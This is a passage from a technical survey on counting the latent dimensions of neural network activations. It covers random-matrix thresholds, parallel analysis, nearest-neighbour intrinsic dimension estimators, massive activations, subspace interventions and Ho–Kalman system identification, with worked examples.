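Gavish and Donoho illustrate their setting with a 100-by-100 matrix that has two real directions, of strengths 1.7 and 2.5. Both are clearly separate from the bulk in a histogram of the singular values. The true rank is two, but the weaker direction's singular value is expected to fall just below the threshold. The rule drops that direction because the observed version is about 36 degrees from the true one, and including it would add more error than it removes.

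Keeping as many components as there are real directions does not give the best reconstruction, even if that number is known. This gives a worst-case error of 5 per direction, compared with 3 for the threshold. For counting directions, it is better to cut at the bulk edge, with a small margin added because the largest noise singular value fluctuates in a finite matrix.

When σ is unknown, the threshold becomes 2.858 times the median singular value. The median for pure noise is about 0.808√*n* σ, so the observed median gives an estimate of σ as long as most of the singular values come from noise.

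That condition fails for an exact table from a trained network, but the formula still returns a number. The earlier function 1/(1 + *k* + *m*) has infinite rank and no noise. Its five-by-five table has a median singular value of 0.011, so the threshold is 0.033 and the formula keeps two components. For the ten-by-ten table, it keeps four. These counts depend on the size of the table and how fast its singular values fall.

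### Parallel analysis

Parallel analysis, which Horn proposed in 1965, estimates the noise level from the data instead of from a formula. The usual version has four steps.

1. Arrange the data with a row for each observation and a column for each coordinate, and subtract each column's mean.
2. Shuffle every column separately. Each coordinate keeps the same values, but any relationship between coordinates disappears.
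3. Compute the eigenvalues of the shuffled data, and repeat with new shuffles.
4. Keep the first component if its eigenvalue is larger than, say, 95 per cent of the largest shuffled eigenvalues. Compare the second with the second-largest shuffled eigenvalues, and so on until a component fails.

The version in *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) uses 19 shuffles by default and keeps a component only if its singular value exceeds the corresponding one in every shuffle.

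The two units with variance 5 and covariance 4 had eigenvalues of 9 and 1. Shuffling removes the covariance, which leaves two eigenvalues close to 5. The 9 is well above that and the 1 is well below, so parallel analysis keeps one component.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) applies parallel analysis to AI models' benchmark scores. On six benchmarks, the second eigenvalue of the correlation matrix was 1.49. The older Kaiser criterion, which keeps every eigenvalue above 1, would have counted a second factor. But the 95th percentile of the second eigenvalue in shuffled data was 1.92, so parallel analysis kept only one factor.

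*Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2017) gave the first rigorous justification for the method. It models the data as signal plus noise. If shuffling leaves the distribution of the noise unchanged and reduces the largest singular value of the signal almost to zero, the shuffled data show the noise level, because Weyl's bound for the largest singular value limits how much the remaining signal can alter that level.

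Shuffling can leave the signal intact. If a direction consists of a single unit, shuffling that unit's values doesn't change its variance, so the shuffled eigenvalue is as large as the original. A layer in which every principal component is a single unit would therefore have a count of about zero, but rotating its axes could make the count much higher.

Strong signals cause another problem, because shuffling turns their variance into apparent noise. Suppose the units of a layer have similar variances and we record very many contexts. After shuffling, all the eigenvalues are close to the average variance of a unit, so parallel analysis keeps only the components with more than average variance. In the earlier list of ten eigenvalues, which began with 50, 30 and 10 per cent, the average is 10 per cent. The method would keep two components and leave the third on the borderline, even if the activations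 contained no noise and all ten directions were real. Recording more contexts would not help, because the average stays the same.

A strong factor can hide weaker ones, a problem known as shadowing. Jha (2026), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals*, simulated 2,000 observations of 200 variables with 12 factors. Raising the strength of one factor from 3 to 18 increased the singular values of the shuffled data, which makes the other 11 factors harder to detect. Jha proposes replacing each value with its rank within its column before shuffling. Ranks limit the influence of extreme values, but they may not cure shadowing, because a factor that dominates a variable also largely determines the order of its values.

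### Correlation over time

Parallel analysis also assumes that the noise in different rows is interchangeable. Activations at successive positions in a text break this assumption because their contexts are almost the same. Shuffling removes the correlation between positions as well as the correlation between units, so the shuffled data no longer resemble the original noise.

Yao calculated how correlation over time widens the bulk. In one example, the coordinates are unrelated to one another, and each new value is 0.4 times the previous one plus a fresh random number of variance 1. With five times as many time steps as coordinates, this correlation raises the edge from 2.094 to 2.875. Part of the increase comes from the higher variance of each coordinate, 1.19, which shuffling preserves, so the shuffled data have an edge at 1.19 × 2.094, or about 2.49. Parallel analysis can therefore count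 noise eigenvalues between 2.49 and 2.875 as signal.

A random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step, is an extreme case. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, showed that in a long walk with many more dimensions than steps, the *k*th principal component accounts for 6/(π²*k*²) of the variance. The first component accounts for 61 per cent and the first 12 together for 95 per cent. The participation ratio is exactly 2.5, although the walk moves independently in every dimension.

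Taking the change from each step to the next, called differencing, can remove the correlation. *Structural coarse-graining enables noise-robust functional connectivity and reveals hidden inter-subject variability* (2026) reports that unrelated random walks follow the Marčenko–Pastur law again after differencing. Differencing a network's activations, though, would replace the state with the change in the state, which may have a different number of dimensions. Dobriban suggests a Fourier transform, which makes the values of a stationary series approximately uncorrelated, but has not proved that parallel analysis then works.

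An easier way with a trained network is to generate many independent sequences and record one position from each, so that the rows are independent from the start.

Correlation over time can also be useful, because independent noise at one step doesn't predict the noise at the next. *Identifying the number of factors from singular values* (2014) counts factors from the covariances between observations at different times. This method also has a detection limit, below which it can't distinguish factors from noise.

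### A benchmark with known dimensions

In *Estimating the dimensionality of the manifold underlying multi-electrode neural recordings*, Altan, Solla and colleagues (2021) tested several estimators on simulated brain recordings whose true dimension they had chosen. They drew latent signals, six in most tests, from the firing rates of neurons in a monkey's motor cortex and mixed them at random into 96 channels. They left some data sets linear and made others nonlinear by applying an exponential function to each channel's values.

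Three of the methods use principal components: a 90 per cent variance cutoff, the participation ratio, and parallel analysis with 200 shuffles. The other methods allow for curved data. The Levina–Bickel and Two Nearest Neighbours methods use distances between neighbouring points, and Fisher separability measures how easily a plane can separate one point from the rest.

| Method | Linear data, no noise | Strongly nonlinear data, no noise | Data with noise |
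|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent of variance | Accurate | Far too high | Not reported |
| Participation ratio | Accurate | Far too high | Not reported |
| Parallel analysis | Accurate | Too high, but the best of the linear methods | Too high by a similar amount at every noise level |
| Levina–Bickel | Accurate | Accurate | About 200 per cent too high on nonlinear data with 1 per cent noise |
| Two Nearest Neighbours | Accurate | Accurate | About 200 per cent too high on nonlinear data with 1 per cent noise |
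| Fisher separability | Accurate | Slightly too low | Not reported |

Errors among the linear methods exceeded 400 per cent on the strongly nonlinear data, which for a true value of six means an estimate above 30. Parallel analysis remained accurate when the nonlinearity was mild. Altan and colleagues judged the variance cutoff the least accurate method overall, although they had chosen its 90 per cent threshold because it worked on the noise-free linear data.

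The noise tests didn't include the cutoff, but a calculation shows how it would behave. Suppose six equally strong signals share 96 channels with independent noise. If the noise has 10 per cent of the signal's variance, the six signal directions hold more than 90 per cent of the total variance, so the cutoff keeps six components. At 20 per cent noise they hold less than 90 per cent, so the cutoff adds 33 noise components to reach that level, for a total of 39.

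Altan and colleagues added noise with 1, 10 and 20 per cent of the signal's variance (20, 10 and 7 decibels). The theory doesn't explain why parallel analysis kept extra components. With 1 per cent noise, the seventh eigenvalue of linear data should be about a hundredth of a channel's variance, far below the eigenvalues of the shuffled data.

Removing noise before estimating the dimension helped. For linear data, rebuilding the recordings from the leading principal components, with parallel analysis used to choose how many to keep, gave correct estimates even at high noise. For nonlinear data, two neural networks, each trained on half of the channels, compressed their inputs into matching summaries. Noise that is independent across channels can't contribute to the match, but the estimates from this method were still about twice the true value at 20 per cent noise.

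All the methods failed above about 20 dimensions, even without noise. The limit for parallel analysis probably comes from the number of channels. If *d* equally strong signals mix at random into *N* channels, the smallest signal eigenvalue is about (√(*N*/*d*) − 1)² times the average variance of a channel. This eigenvalue falls below the average variance once *d* exceeds *N*/4, which is 24 for 96 channels. By the same calculation, parallel analysis on a layer of 768 units could count up to about 190 such directions.

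Neighbour-based methods are limited instead by how much data they need. Altan and colleagues cite an estimate that the correlation dimension, an older method on which many of the nonlinear ones build, needs about 10^(*d*/2) samples for *d* dimensions, which is 1,000 samples for six dimensions and ten billion for 20.

Chun and colleagues later compared versions of the participation ratio on four sets of recordings from the visual cortex of mice, macaques and humans. The true dimensions are unknown, as with their language model, so an estimate that converged quickly could still be wrong.

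## Directions that are spanned but unused, curved, or used but faint

A threshold set at the right noise level can show that the activations vary along a direction, but not that the network's predictions depend on it. Variance is a poor guide to that dependence. A single hidden number can spread over many strong directions, fluctuations with very large variance can leave the output unchanged, and a feature that the network needs for every answer can account for a twentieth of the total variance.

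### One variable in several dimensions

Suppose a layer stores an angle as a point on a ring. If the points are spread evenly, the covariance matrix has two equal eigenvalues and the participation ratio is 2. Any sensible threshold keeps both components, even though the angle is a single number.

Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, call the two counts the intrinsic dimension and the embedding dimension. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of continuous variables needed to locate a point on the surface where the activity lies. The embedding dimension is the number of linear dimensions the surface spans, which earlier sections called the span dimension. A flat ring has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and an embedding dimension of 2.

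Bending the ring raises only the embedding dimension. If the coordinates are cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ and so on up to sin 5θ, the points span ten dimensions with equal variance in each, but θ alone still determines each point. Jazayeri and Ostojic cite recordings of head-direction cells in mice whose activity lay on a ring so twisted that its embedding dimension was much larger than one. They propose that the intrinsic dimension reflects what information a population of neurons holds, and that the embedding dimension reflects how the brain processes it.

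Language models also represent some variables along curves. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, decides where to break lines in text of fixed width, which requires it to count the characters since the last line break. A linear regression on the residual stream after the first layer predicted this count with an R² of 0.985, but a good linear fit does not mean that the model stores the count along a single line. When they averaged the next layer's activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages, they needed six components to reach 95 per cent of the variance. The averages form a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three components. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a similar helix in Llama-3.1-8B.

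Gurnee and colleagues explain the shape as a compromise. A separate dimension for each count would take 150 dimensions, while a single line would not keep the counts distinct enough. A rippled curve keeps nearby counts apart in only a few dimensions. The model uses the six dimensions to represent one variable, the count.

### The two-nearest-neighbour estimator

A small piece of a curved surface is nearly flat, so an estimator can avoid the effect of curvature by using only points that are close together. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) uses only two distances for each point, $r_1$ to its nearest neighbour and $r_2$ to its second nearest.

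Suppose the points lie in *d* dimensions and have a roughly constant density nearby. For a given $r_2$, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of that radius. A ball whose radius is μ times smaller has a fraction $\mu^{-d}$ of the volume, so

$$P\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1}>\mu\right)=\mu^{-d}$$

In one dimension, half of the points have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as their nearest. In two dimensions a quarter do, and in ten dimensions about one in a thousand. The ratio of the two distances is therefore usually close to 1 in high dimensions.

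The formula implies that the logarithm of the ratio averages 1/*d*. The maximum-likelihood estimate from *n* points is the reciprocal of the observed average:

$$\hat d=\frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log(r_{i,2}/r_{i,1})}$$

Facco and colleagues instead fit a straight line to the distribution of the ratios, after dropping the largest tenth. With 2,500 points, their estimate was 2.01 for a rolled-up sheet and 13.91 for a 14-dimensional cube. Dropping the largest ratios matters when the data has many outliers. On one such 20-dimensional dataset, the estimate was 22.16 without them and 6.05 with them.

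An invertible linear map cannot change the true intrinsic dimension, so this dimension does not depend on scale as PCA does. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) requires such invariance before a dimension count can be read as a fact about the model. The estimate from a finite sample can still change, because stretching the space changes which points are neighbours.

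### Noise at small distances

The distances to the nearest neighbours are also the ones that noise distorts most. Independent noise in many directions adds about the same amount to every squared distance, which pulls the ratios towards 1. For example, if two neighbours are at distances 1 and 2 and noise adds 4 to both squares, the distances become √5 and √8, and the logarithm of their ratio falls from 0.69 to 0.235. If every logarithm shrank by the same factor, the estimate would roughly triple.

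Facco and colleagues tested this with 50,000 points on a plane and slight noise in 20 directions. The estimate from all the points was too high, but random subsets of about 1,000 gave the correct answer of 2. The spacing of the points explains the difference. With 50,000 points on a unit square, a point's nearest neighbor is typically about 0.002 away. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.0002 in each of 20 directions separates two points by about 0.0013, which is similar. With 1,000 points, the typical spacing is 0.016 and the noise barely matters. More data therefore makes this estimator worse once the spacing approaches the size of the noise. Facco and colleagues recommend plotting the estimate against subset size and looking for a range where it stays constant.

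Two other remedies keep all the data. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) describes Gride, a method that uses ratios of distances to farther neighbours. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that enlarges each point's neighbourhood for as long as the density inside it appears constant. Judging the density requires the dimension, so the method alternates between judging the density and estimating the dimension until the estimate settles. On a noisy sine curve, whose true dimension is 1, the two-nearest-neighbour method returned about 2, and the repeated adjustments brought the estimate down towards 1.

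Neither remedy fully solves the problem. Larger neighbourhoods include more curvature, which can also inflate the estimate. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) compared eight estimates on 14 test surfaces and found that all eight were too high on average at the strongest noise.

### Intrinsic dimension and the number of latent coordinates

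Even a perfect estimate of intrinsic dimension can differ from the number of coordinates in the latent state. In the exclusive-or process, the 36 beliefs span four dimensions, but as isolated points they have an intrinsic dimension of zero. A trained transformer's activations differ slightly between contexts with the same belief, so the nearest neighbours of a point will often share its belief. The estimator then measures the dimension of these slight differences and doesn't capture how activations vary between beliefs.

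The beliefs of Mess3 form a fractal, so their intrinsic dimension need not be a whole number. It is below two because each token shrinks a small patch of the belief triangle to less than a tenth of its area on average (geometric mean), and only three tokens are possible. After many tokens, the likely beliefs therefore fit into patches whose total area is close to zero. The linear count of two is still the better answer here, since updating the belief requires both coordinates.

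Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, object to the estimates for a different reason. Most network layers can stretch distances only by a limited factor, so they cannot raise the intrinsic dimension. The true dimension should therefore stay the same or fall from layer to layer. Published estimates usually rise in the early layers and fall later, so they cannot be tracking the true value, even with a constant bias. Schulte and Rügamer also show that the estimators greatly underestimate the true dimension when it is in the hundreds or thousands.

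Their argument is strong for image networks, where each layer's activations depend only on those of the layer before. They found a similar rise in three language models, including Llama-3.1-8B, using the activations at the last token of each prompt. That case is less clear because attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so the dimension at the last position can grow while the dimension of all positions together does not.

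### Very large activations

Activations contain much information that a prediction may not need. Many transformers add a position signal to the residual stream, which contributes variance even when the latent state does not depend on position. Details of the input can also reach the late layers of an untrained network. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) reports an experiment in which one input bit could be read with at least 98 per cent accuracy from the second-to-last layer of a network with random weights.

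A few huge values produce the most extreme variance in language models. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that the largest activation in a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. In this model, the huge values occur in two of the 4,096 coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

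One such value can dominate a PCA. Suppose we record every position in passages of 100 tokens, and one coordinate is 2,557 at the first token and close to zero elsewhere. Its variance is about 65,000. If the other 4,095 coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.5, their variances add up to about 1,000. The large coordinate then accounts for 98 per cent of the total variance, so a 95 per cent cutoff keeps one component, which records only whether a token is the first in its passage.

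Sun and colleagues tested what massive activations do by changing four of them in the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero made perplexity, a measure of prediction error, infinite. Replacing them with their averages over 100 sequences left perplexity at 5.47 on one set of texts and raised it from 8.57 to 8.59 on another. The model therefore needs these activations, but they can be held constant.

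This is a problem for PCA, which subtracts the mean first. Across sequences, the largest activation has a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141. PCA on first tokens alone would discard the mean, which the model needs, and keep the fluctuation, which has a variance of about 20,000 but almost no effect on the predictions.

Other models differ in how much they need the constant. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated both tests:

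| Model | Perplexity, unchanged | Set to zero | Set to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |

The effect on a dimension count also depends on the layer. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that one or two early blocks add the massive activations, and late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. The layers in between can therefore look compressed. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) identifies massive activations as the main cause of the low singular-value entropy in middle layers, which researchers had observed as a separate phenomenon.

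Researchers still dispute whether networks need massive activations. The 2026 experiments on their origin showed that changing how a network normalises its activations can suppress the massive ones without making predictions worse. But *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave two small models a protected channel for their answers, and the massive activations reappeared inside it. Experimenters can avoid much of the problem when counting latent states by leaving out the affected tokens.

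### Features that are used but faint

Lampinen and colleagues designed an experiment in which two features matter equally to the output. They trained a four-layer network on lists of 32 bits, with two yes-or-no outputs. The easy output copies one input bit, and the hard one indicates whether the sum of four other bits is odd. The network learned both perfectly, and its last layer computes each by linearly classifying the activations just before it.

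The easy feature nevertheless explained over half of the variance in those activations, and the hard feature about 5 per cent (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Representation biases*). A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters that differed only in the easy feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only two components, the network was still perfectly accurate on the easy feature, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

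They also checked that the network uses both features. For each feature, they took the difference between typical activations with and without it, then added or subtracted a multiple of that difference. This could reverse one answer for every input without changing the other, and the hard feature needed a smaller change. The last layer is evidently more sensitive to the hard feature, which compensates for its smaller signal. Ordinary training produced this imbalance, whereas Li and colleagues created theirs by hand.

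The gap is partly due to the order of learning, since training the hard feature first narrowed it but did not close it. The network might also spread the hard feature over partial results, so Lampinen and colleagues measured the variance explained by every combination of the four relevant bits. The gap disappeared only when they combined this broader measure with training the hard feature first. Rare features also received less variance than common ones, and in transformers, features that came later in the output generally received less than earlier ones. However, one optimiser with moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training) slightly favoured the hard feature.

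A network could accurately track a latent state that changes slowly or occurs rarely, even if that state accounts for little of the variance in its activations. A cutoff that keeps only the highest-variance components would drop that state.

### A planted variable with eight states

Jerpelea's experiment with ordinary prose contains such a case. The hidden variable has eight states arranged in a ring. At each token, it stays in its current state with probability 0.95 and otherwise moves to one of the two neighbouring states. Gemma-2-2B wrote the text while Jerpelea pushed its activations in a different direction for each state. The directions were unrelated, so the states form a ring only because of how the variable moves between them. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on about 100 million tokens of this text.

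An ideal observer who knows the writing model and the ring identifies the current state correctly 76.2 per cent of the time. A regression on the new transformer's activations identified it correctly 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent expected from guessing, and its R² for the full belief was 0.49.

Two control models show that most of this success comes from recognising the style of recent tokens. The first was trained on text written without any pushing. Its R² was low, but it identified the state better than chance because the eight directions also occur in ordinary text. The second was trained on text with the same eight directions, but its variable jumped to any other state with equal probability. It reached an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of 0.52, so learning the ring adds about 0.08 to the R². Before the variable's first move, when the ring structure is no help, this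 control did as well as the main model.

Jerpelea also averaged the activations for all tokens written in each state. In layers 9 to 11, the eight averages appeared in ring order when plotted on their top two principal components. But the activation for a token written just after a move from state 2 to state 3 may still carry traces of state 2. Because every move is to a neighbour, such traces pull neighbouring averages together and can produce a ring on their own. When Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first move, the ring no longer appeared in the top two components.

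A targeted search still found it. The fit looks for two directions *u* and *v* in which the average $\mu_i$ for state *i*, measured from the overall mean, follows a circle:

$$\mu_i\approx u\cos\frac{2\pi i}{8}+v\sin\frac{2\pi i}{8}$$

This pattern explained 38 per cent of the variance among the averages in layer 11. The true order fit best of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight states on a ring, but ranked somewhere in the middle in both control models.

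The rank is good evidence that the network learned the order, even allowing for a choice among 12 layers. The 38 per cent is less impressive, because the fit explains 29 per cent of the variance when averaged over all the orders, and the ring adds only about nine points to that. The average is 2/7 because eight averages vary in seven dimensions and the pattern uses two of them. Jerpelea suggests that the ring is faint because the variable matters little to prediction, with each token giving only 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about it. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) Finding the ring also required knowing what to look for, and Jerpelea did not test whether the model uses it.

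### Deleting and swapping subspaces

An intervention can test for use directly. Run the network on two contexts, a base and a source, and record the activations $h_b$ and $h_s$ at the same place. If the columns of *P* are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace in question, replace the base activations with

$$h_b+PP^\top(h_s-h_b)$$

and let the rest of the computation continue. This swaps in the source's values inside the subspace and leaves everything else alone. To delete the subspace, use the average activations in place of $h_s$.

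Interventions can measure how much a direction affects predictions in a way that does not depend on the scale of the activations. Suppose activations have variance λ along a direction, and moving them one unit along it changes a prediction by *g*. The direction then contributes λ*g*² to the variance of the prediction. Rescaling the activation and compensating in its outgoing weights multiplies λ and divides *g*² by the same factor, so the contribution stays the same. It is zero for an unused direction, whatever the variance, and can be large for a faint direction if *g* is large enough.

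The test has to measure effects on many possible futures. A small change affects a single outcome, such as the odds between two next words, only through its component along one direction, so measuring that outcome can reveal at most one dimension at a given point. The number of independent outcomes limits the number of directions the test can find, just as the number of columns limits the rank of a Hankel matrix. Next-token outcomes alone would also miss the differences between beliefs in the exclusive-or process that differ only in their predictions about later tokens.

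The strict test is therefore to replace the activation's component in the subspace with the one from a source context, feed the altered network a continuation, and multiply the probabilities it gives to each token to get the continuation's probability. If the subspace holds the whole latent state, every continuation should be as probable as it would have been after the source context. In a recurrent network, one swap in the hidden vector is enough. In a transformer, later positions can read the earlier tokens again and rebuild the old state, so the swap has to cover every position in a layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that copying all activations at every position of one layer has exactly the same effect as replacing the input, if the two contexts have equal length.

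Gurnee and colleagues used both kinds of intervention on the six-dimensional subspace for character counts, though they looked only at the next token. Deleting the leading components of the count averages made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. They then took a prompt with 42 characters on its last line and, within the six dimensions, replaced its activations with the averages for other counts. This was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The model clearly uses the subspace, which neither the subspace's variance nor the regression could show.

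### Redundant copies, unfamiliar activations and dormant pathways

A network may use a subspace even if intervening on it has no effect, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. If a later layer takes the larger of two identical copies, deleting either one alone changes nothing, but deleting both shows that the network needs the information. Gurnee and colleagues changed the count in three neighbouring layers and at the last two tokens, since the model represents it at both. Swapping larger sets of directions and positions together helps avoid mistaking a used subspace for an unused one, but there are soon too many combinations to test.

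Interventions can also create activations that never occur in normal operation. Suppose the activations lie on a ring, and an experimenter takes the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) and copies the first coordinate of the second point into the first. The result is (0, 0), the centre of the ring, which no context produces. The network's response to it may reveal little about normal operation. Setting values to zero is especially risky. LLaMA2-7B failed when its massive activations were zeroed, although their fluctuations had little effect. Values from real contexts are safer, and an experimenter can check whether the altered activations lie near recorded ones. Moving along the whole curve, as Gurnee and colleagues did, also avoids most of the problem.

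A successful intervention on a direction does not prove that the network normally uses that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how a swap can activate a dormant pathway. Let *a* be a direction that differs between the base and the source but has no effect on the output, and let *b* be a direction that affects the output but has the same value in both. Swapping the whole state has no effect, because the network does not use the difference between the base and the source. But if they differ by 1 along *a*, swapping only the diagonal direction (*a* + *b*)/√2 moves the activations by ½ along *a* and by ½ along *b*. The movement along *b* changes the output, so the diagonal appears to carry the information.

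Makelov and colleagues found a direction of this kind inside a language model. The part of it that distinguished two types of sentence had little influence on the next step of the computation, while a different part caused the effect. Wu and colleagues dispute their interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024).

Comparing the effect of swapping the subspace with that of swapping the whole state reveals the problem. In the example, swapping the other diagonal, (*a* − *b*)/√2, moves the activations by −½ along *b* and cancels the first effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts generally add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining directions have an opposite effect on the output.

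Such excesses are common when a training procedure chooses the subspace. Distributed alignment search, a standard method, adjusts a subspace until swapping it produces the desired output. In a test on film reviews with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a single direction chosen this way changed the output three times as much as replacing the entire input did. Across six small models, the factor ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz stopped rewarding larger effects and instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the input.

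A search for the smallest subspace that changes the output at least as much as the whole state does could stop at one dimension even when the network uses several. Requiring the subspace to match the whole state's effect for every pair of contexts and every continuation would prevent this. The interventions on trained models described so far did not search for the number of dimensions this way. Emneby and colleagues fixed it in advance, and Gurnee and colleagues got six from a 95 per cent variance cutoff.

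## State size from inputs and outputs: subspace identification

The variance along a direction shows how far different contexts move the activations along it, and an intervention shows how much the direction affects the predictions. For linear systems, subspace identification methods combine both measures to find the size of a system's state from its inputs and outputs alone.

### Controllability and observability

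A linear state-space system has a state *x* of *n* numbers. At each step *k* it receives an input *u* and produces an output *y*:

$$x_{k+1}=Ax_k+Bu_k,\qquad y_k=Cx_k$$

Here the same matrix *A* multiplies the state at every step and the input is added, whereas a weighted automaton multiplies its state by a different matrix for each symbol.

A simple example is a system with two numbers in its state. At each step the first shrinks to 0.9 of its value and the second to 0.5. The input is added to both, and the output is their sum. After a single input of 1, the outputs are 0.9^*k* + 0.5^*k*, starting from *k* = 0, which gives 2, 1.4, 1.06, 0.854 and so on. This sequence is the impulse response. In general its values are *CB*, *CAB*, *CA*²*B* and so on. The factors 0.9 and 0.5 are the eigenvalues of *A*, which engineers call poles.

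A direction of the state is controllable if past inputs can move the state along it, and observable if it affects future outputs. Suppose we add a third number to the state that shrinks to 0.7 times its value at each step. If the input never reaches it, it stays at zero. If the input reaches it but the output doesn't depend on it, it varies without affecting the output. Neither case changes the impulse response, so the smallest equivalent system still has two numbers. Adding an exact copy of the first number would not raise the count either, because no input could move the copy and the original separately.

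*Non-asymptotic Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems Using Multiple Trajectories* (2020) gives the standard tests. The system is controllable if the first of these matrices has rank *n*, and observable if the second does:

$$\begin{pmatrix}B&AB&\cdots&A^{n-1}B\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}C\\CA\\\vdots\\CA^{n-1}\end{pmatrix}$$

If a system passes both tests, no smaller linear system has the same impulse response.

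The difference can be large. *Finite Sample Analysis of MIMO Systems Identification* (Sun, Li and Mo, 2023) simulates heat spreading across a square plate with four heat sources and one sensor at the centre. The model tracks 16 temperatures, but the smallest system with the same input-output behaviour has only three state variables. PCA on the 16 temperatures would count every pattern the sources can produce, including patterns that cancel out at the sensor.

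### The Ho–Kalman procedure

Ho and Kalman published the original method in 1966. *Non-asymptotic Identification of LTI Systems from a Single Trajectory* (Oymak and Ozay, 2018) describes a form of it that also handles noisy measurements. The steps for one input and one output are as follows.

1. Measure the impulse response, either by applying an impulse or by regressing each output on the inputs before it.
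2. Arrange the values in a Hankel matrix, with $CA^{i+j-2}B$ in row *i* and column *j*.
3. Make two smaller matrices, $H^-$ without the last column and $H^+$ without the first. Each entry of $H^+$ is one time step later than the matching entry of $H^-$.
4. Choose the order *n*, which is the size of the state. Keep the *n* largest singular values of $H^-$, so that $H^-\approx UDV^\top$, and set $O=UD^{1/2}$ and $Q=D^{1/2}V^\top$.
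5. Take *C* from the first row of *O* and *B* from the first column of *Q*, and compute $A=O^{+}H^{+}Q^{+}$, where the plus signs on *O* and *Q* mark pseudoinverses.

This is the spectral algorithm for a one-letter alphabet, so by the earlier rank theorem, the rank of a large enough table equals the order of the smallest system.

The first four values of the example are enough to recover it. With the simplest factorisation, $H^-$ times the identity matrix,

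$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1.4\\1.4&1.06\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1.4&1.06\\1.06&0.854\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&-0.45\\1&1.4\end{pmatrix}$$

and the eigenvalues of this matrix are 0.9 and 0.5.

### A weak second direction

The three-by-three table for the same system is

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}2&1.4&1.06\\1.4&1.06&0.854\\1.06&0.854&0.719\end{pmatrix}$$

Its singular values are about 3.64, 0.139 and 0, so its rank is two, which is the correct order. But the second direction accounts for only about 0.15 per cent of the squared weight, so a 99 per cent cutoff drops it.

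The terms 0.9^*k* and 0.5^*k* start out equally large and look alike over three steps. The vectors (1, 0.9, 0.81) and (1, 0.5, 0.25) are only 23 degrees apart, so the second singular value, which mostly reflects the difference between them, is small.

Keeping only one singular value therefore gives a single pole of about 0.77, between the two true poles, rather than isolating the slower decay. The resulting system's response starts with 1.94, 1.49 and 1.14, close to the true 2, 1.4 and 1.06, but at *k* = 20 it is 0.009 instead of 0.122. The response decays far too quickly even though the system reproduces more than 99 per cent of the squared weight in the table.

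An error of spectral norm 0.15 can also hide the second direction, because by Weyl's bound a measured singular value of 0.139 would be consistent with a true value of zero. One bad measurement can cause such an error, since each value of the impulse response fills a whole diagonal of the table. If the third value is wrong by 0.15, the error appears in three cells and has a spectral norm of 0.15. Because errors repeat in this way, thresholds for independent errors do not strictly apply to an estimated Hankel matrix.

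### State size from recorded data

It is often impossible to apply a clean impulse to a system, and the only data available is a recording of its ordinary operation. MOESP and N4SID, two widely used algorithms, work from such recordings, using the fact that the past can influence future outputs only through the present state.

1. At each time, collect the recent inputs and outputs into one vector for the past, and the next few inputs and outputs into vectors for the future.
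2. Regress the future outputs on the past and on the future inputs together, and keep only the part predicted from the past.
3. Compute the singular values of that part. The number kept is the order.
4. Recover the matrices of the system from the singular vectors.

If the inputs are correlated over time, step 2 needs to separate out the future inputs. Otherwise the regression would include their effect in its estimate of the system's memory.

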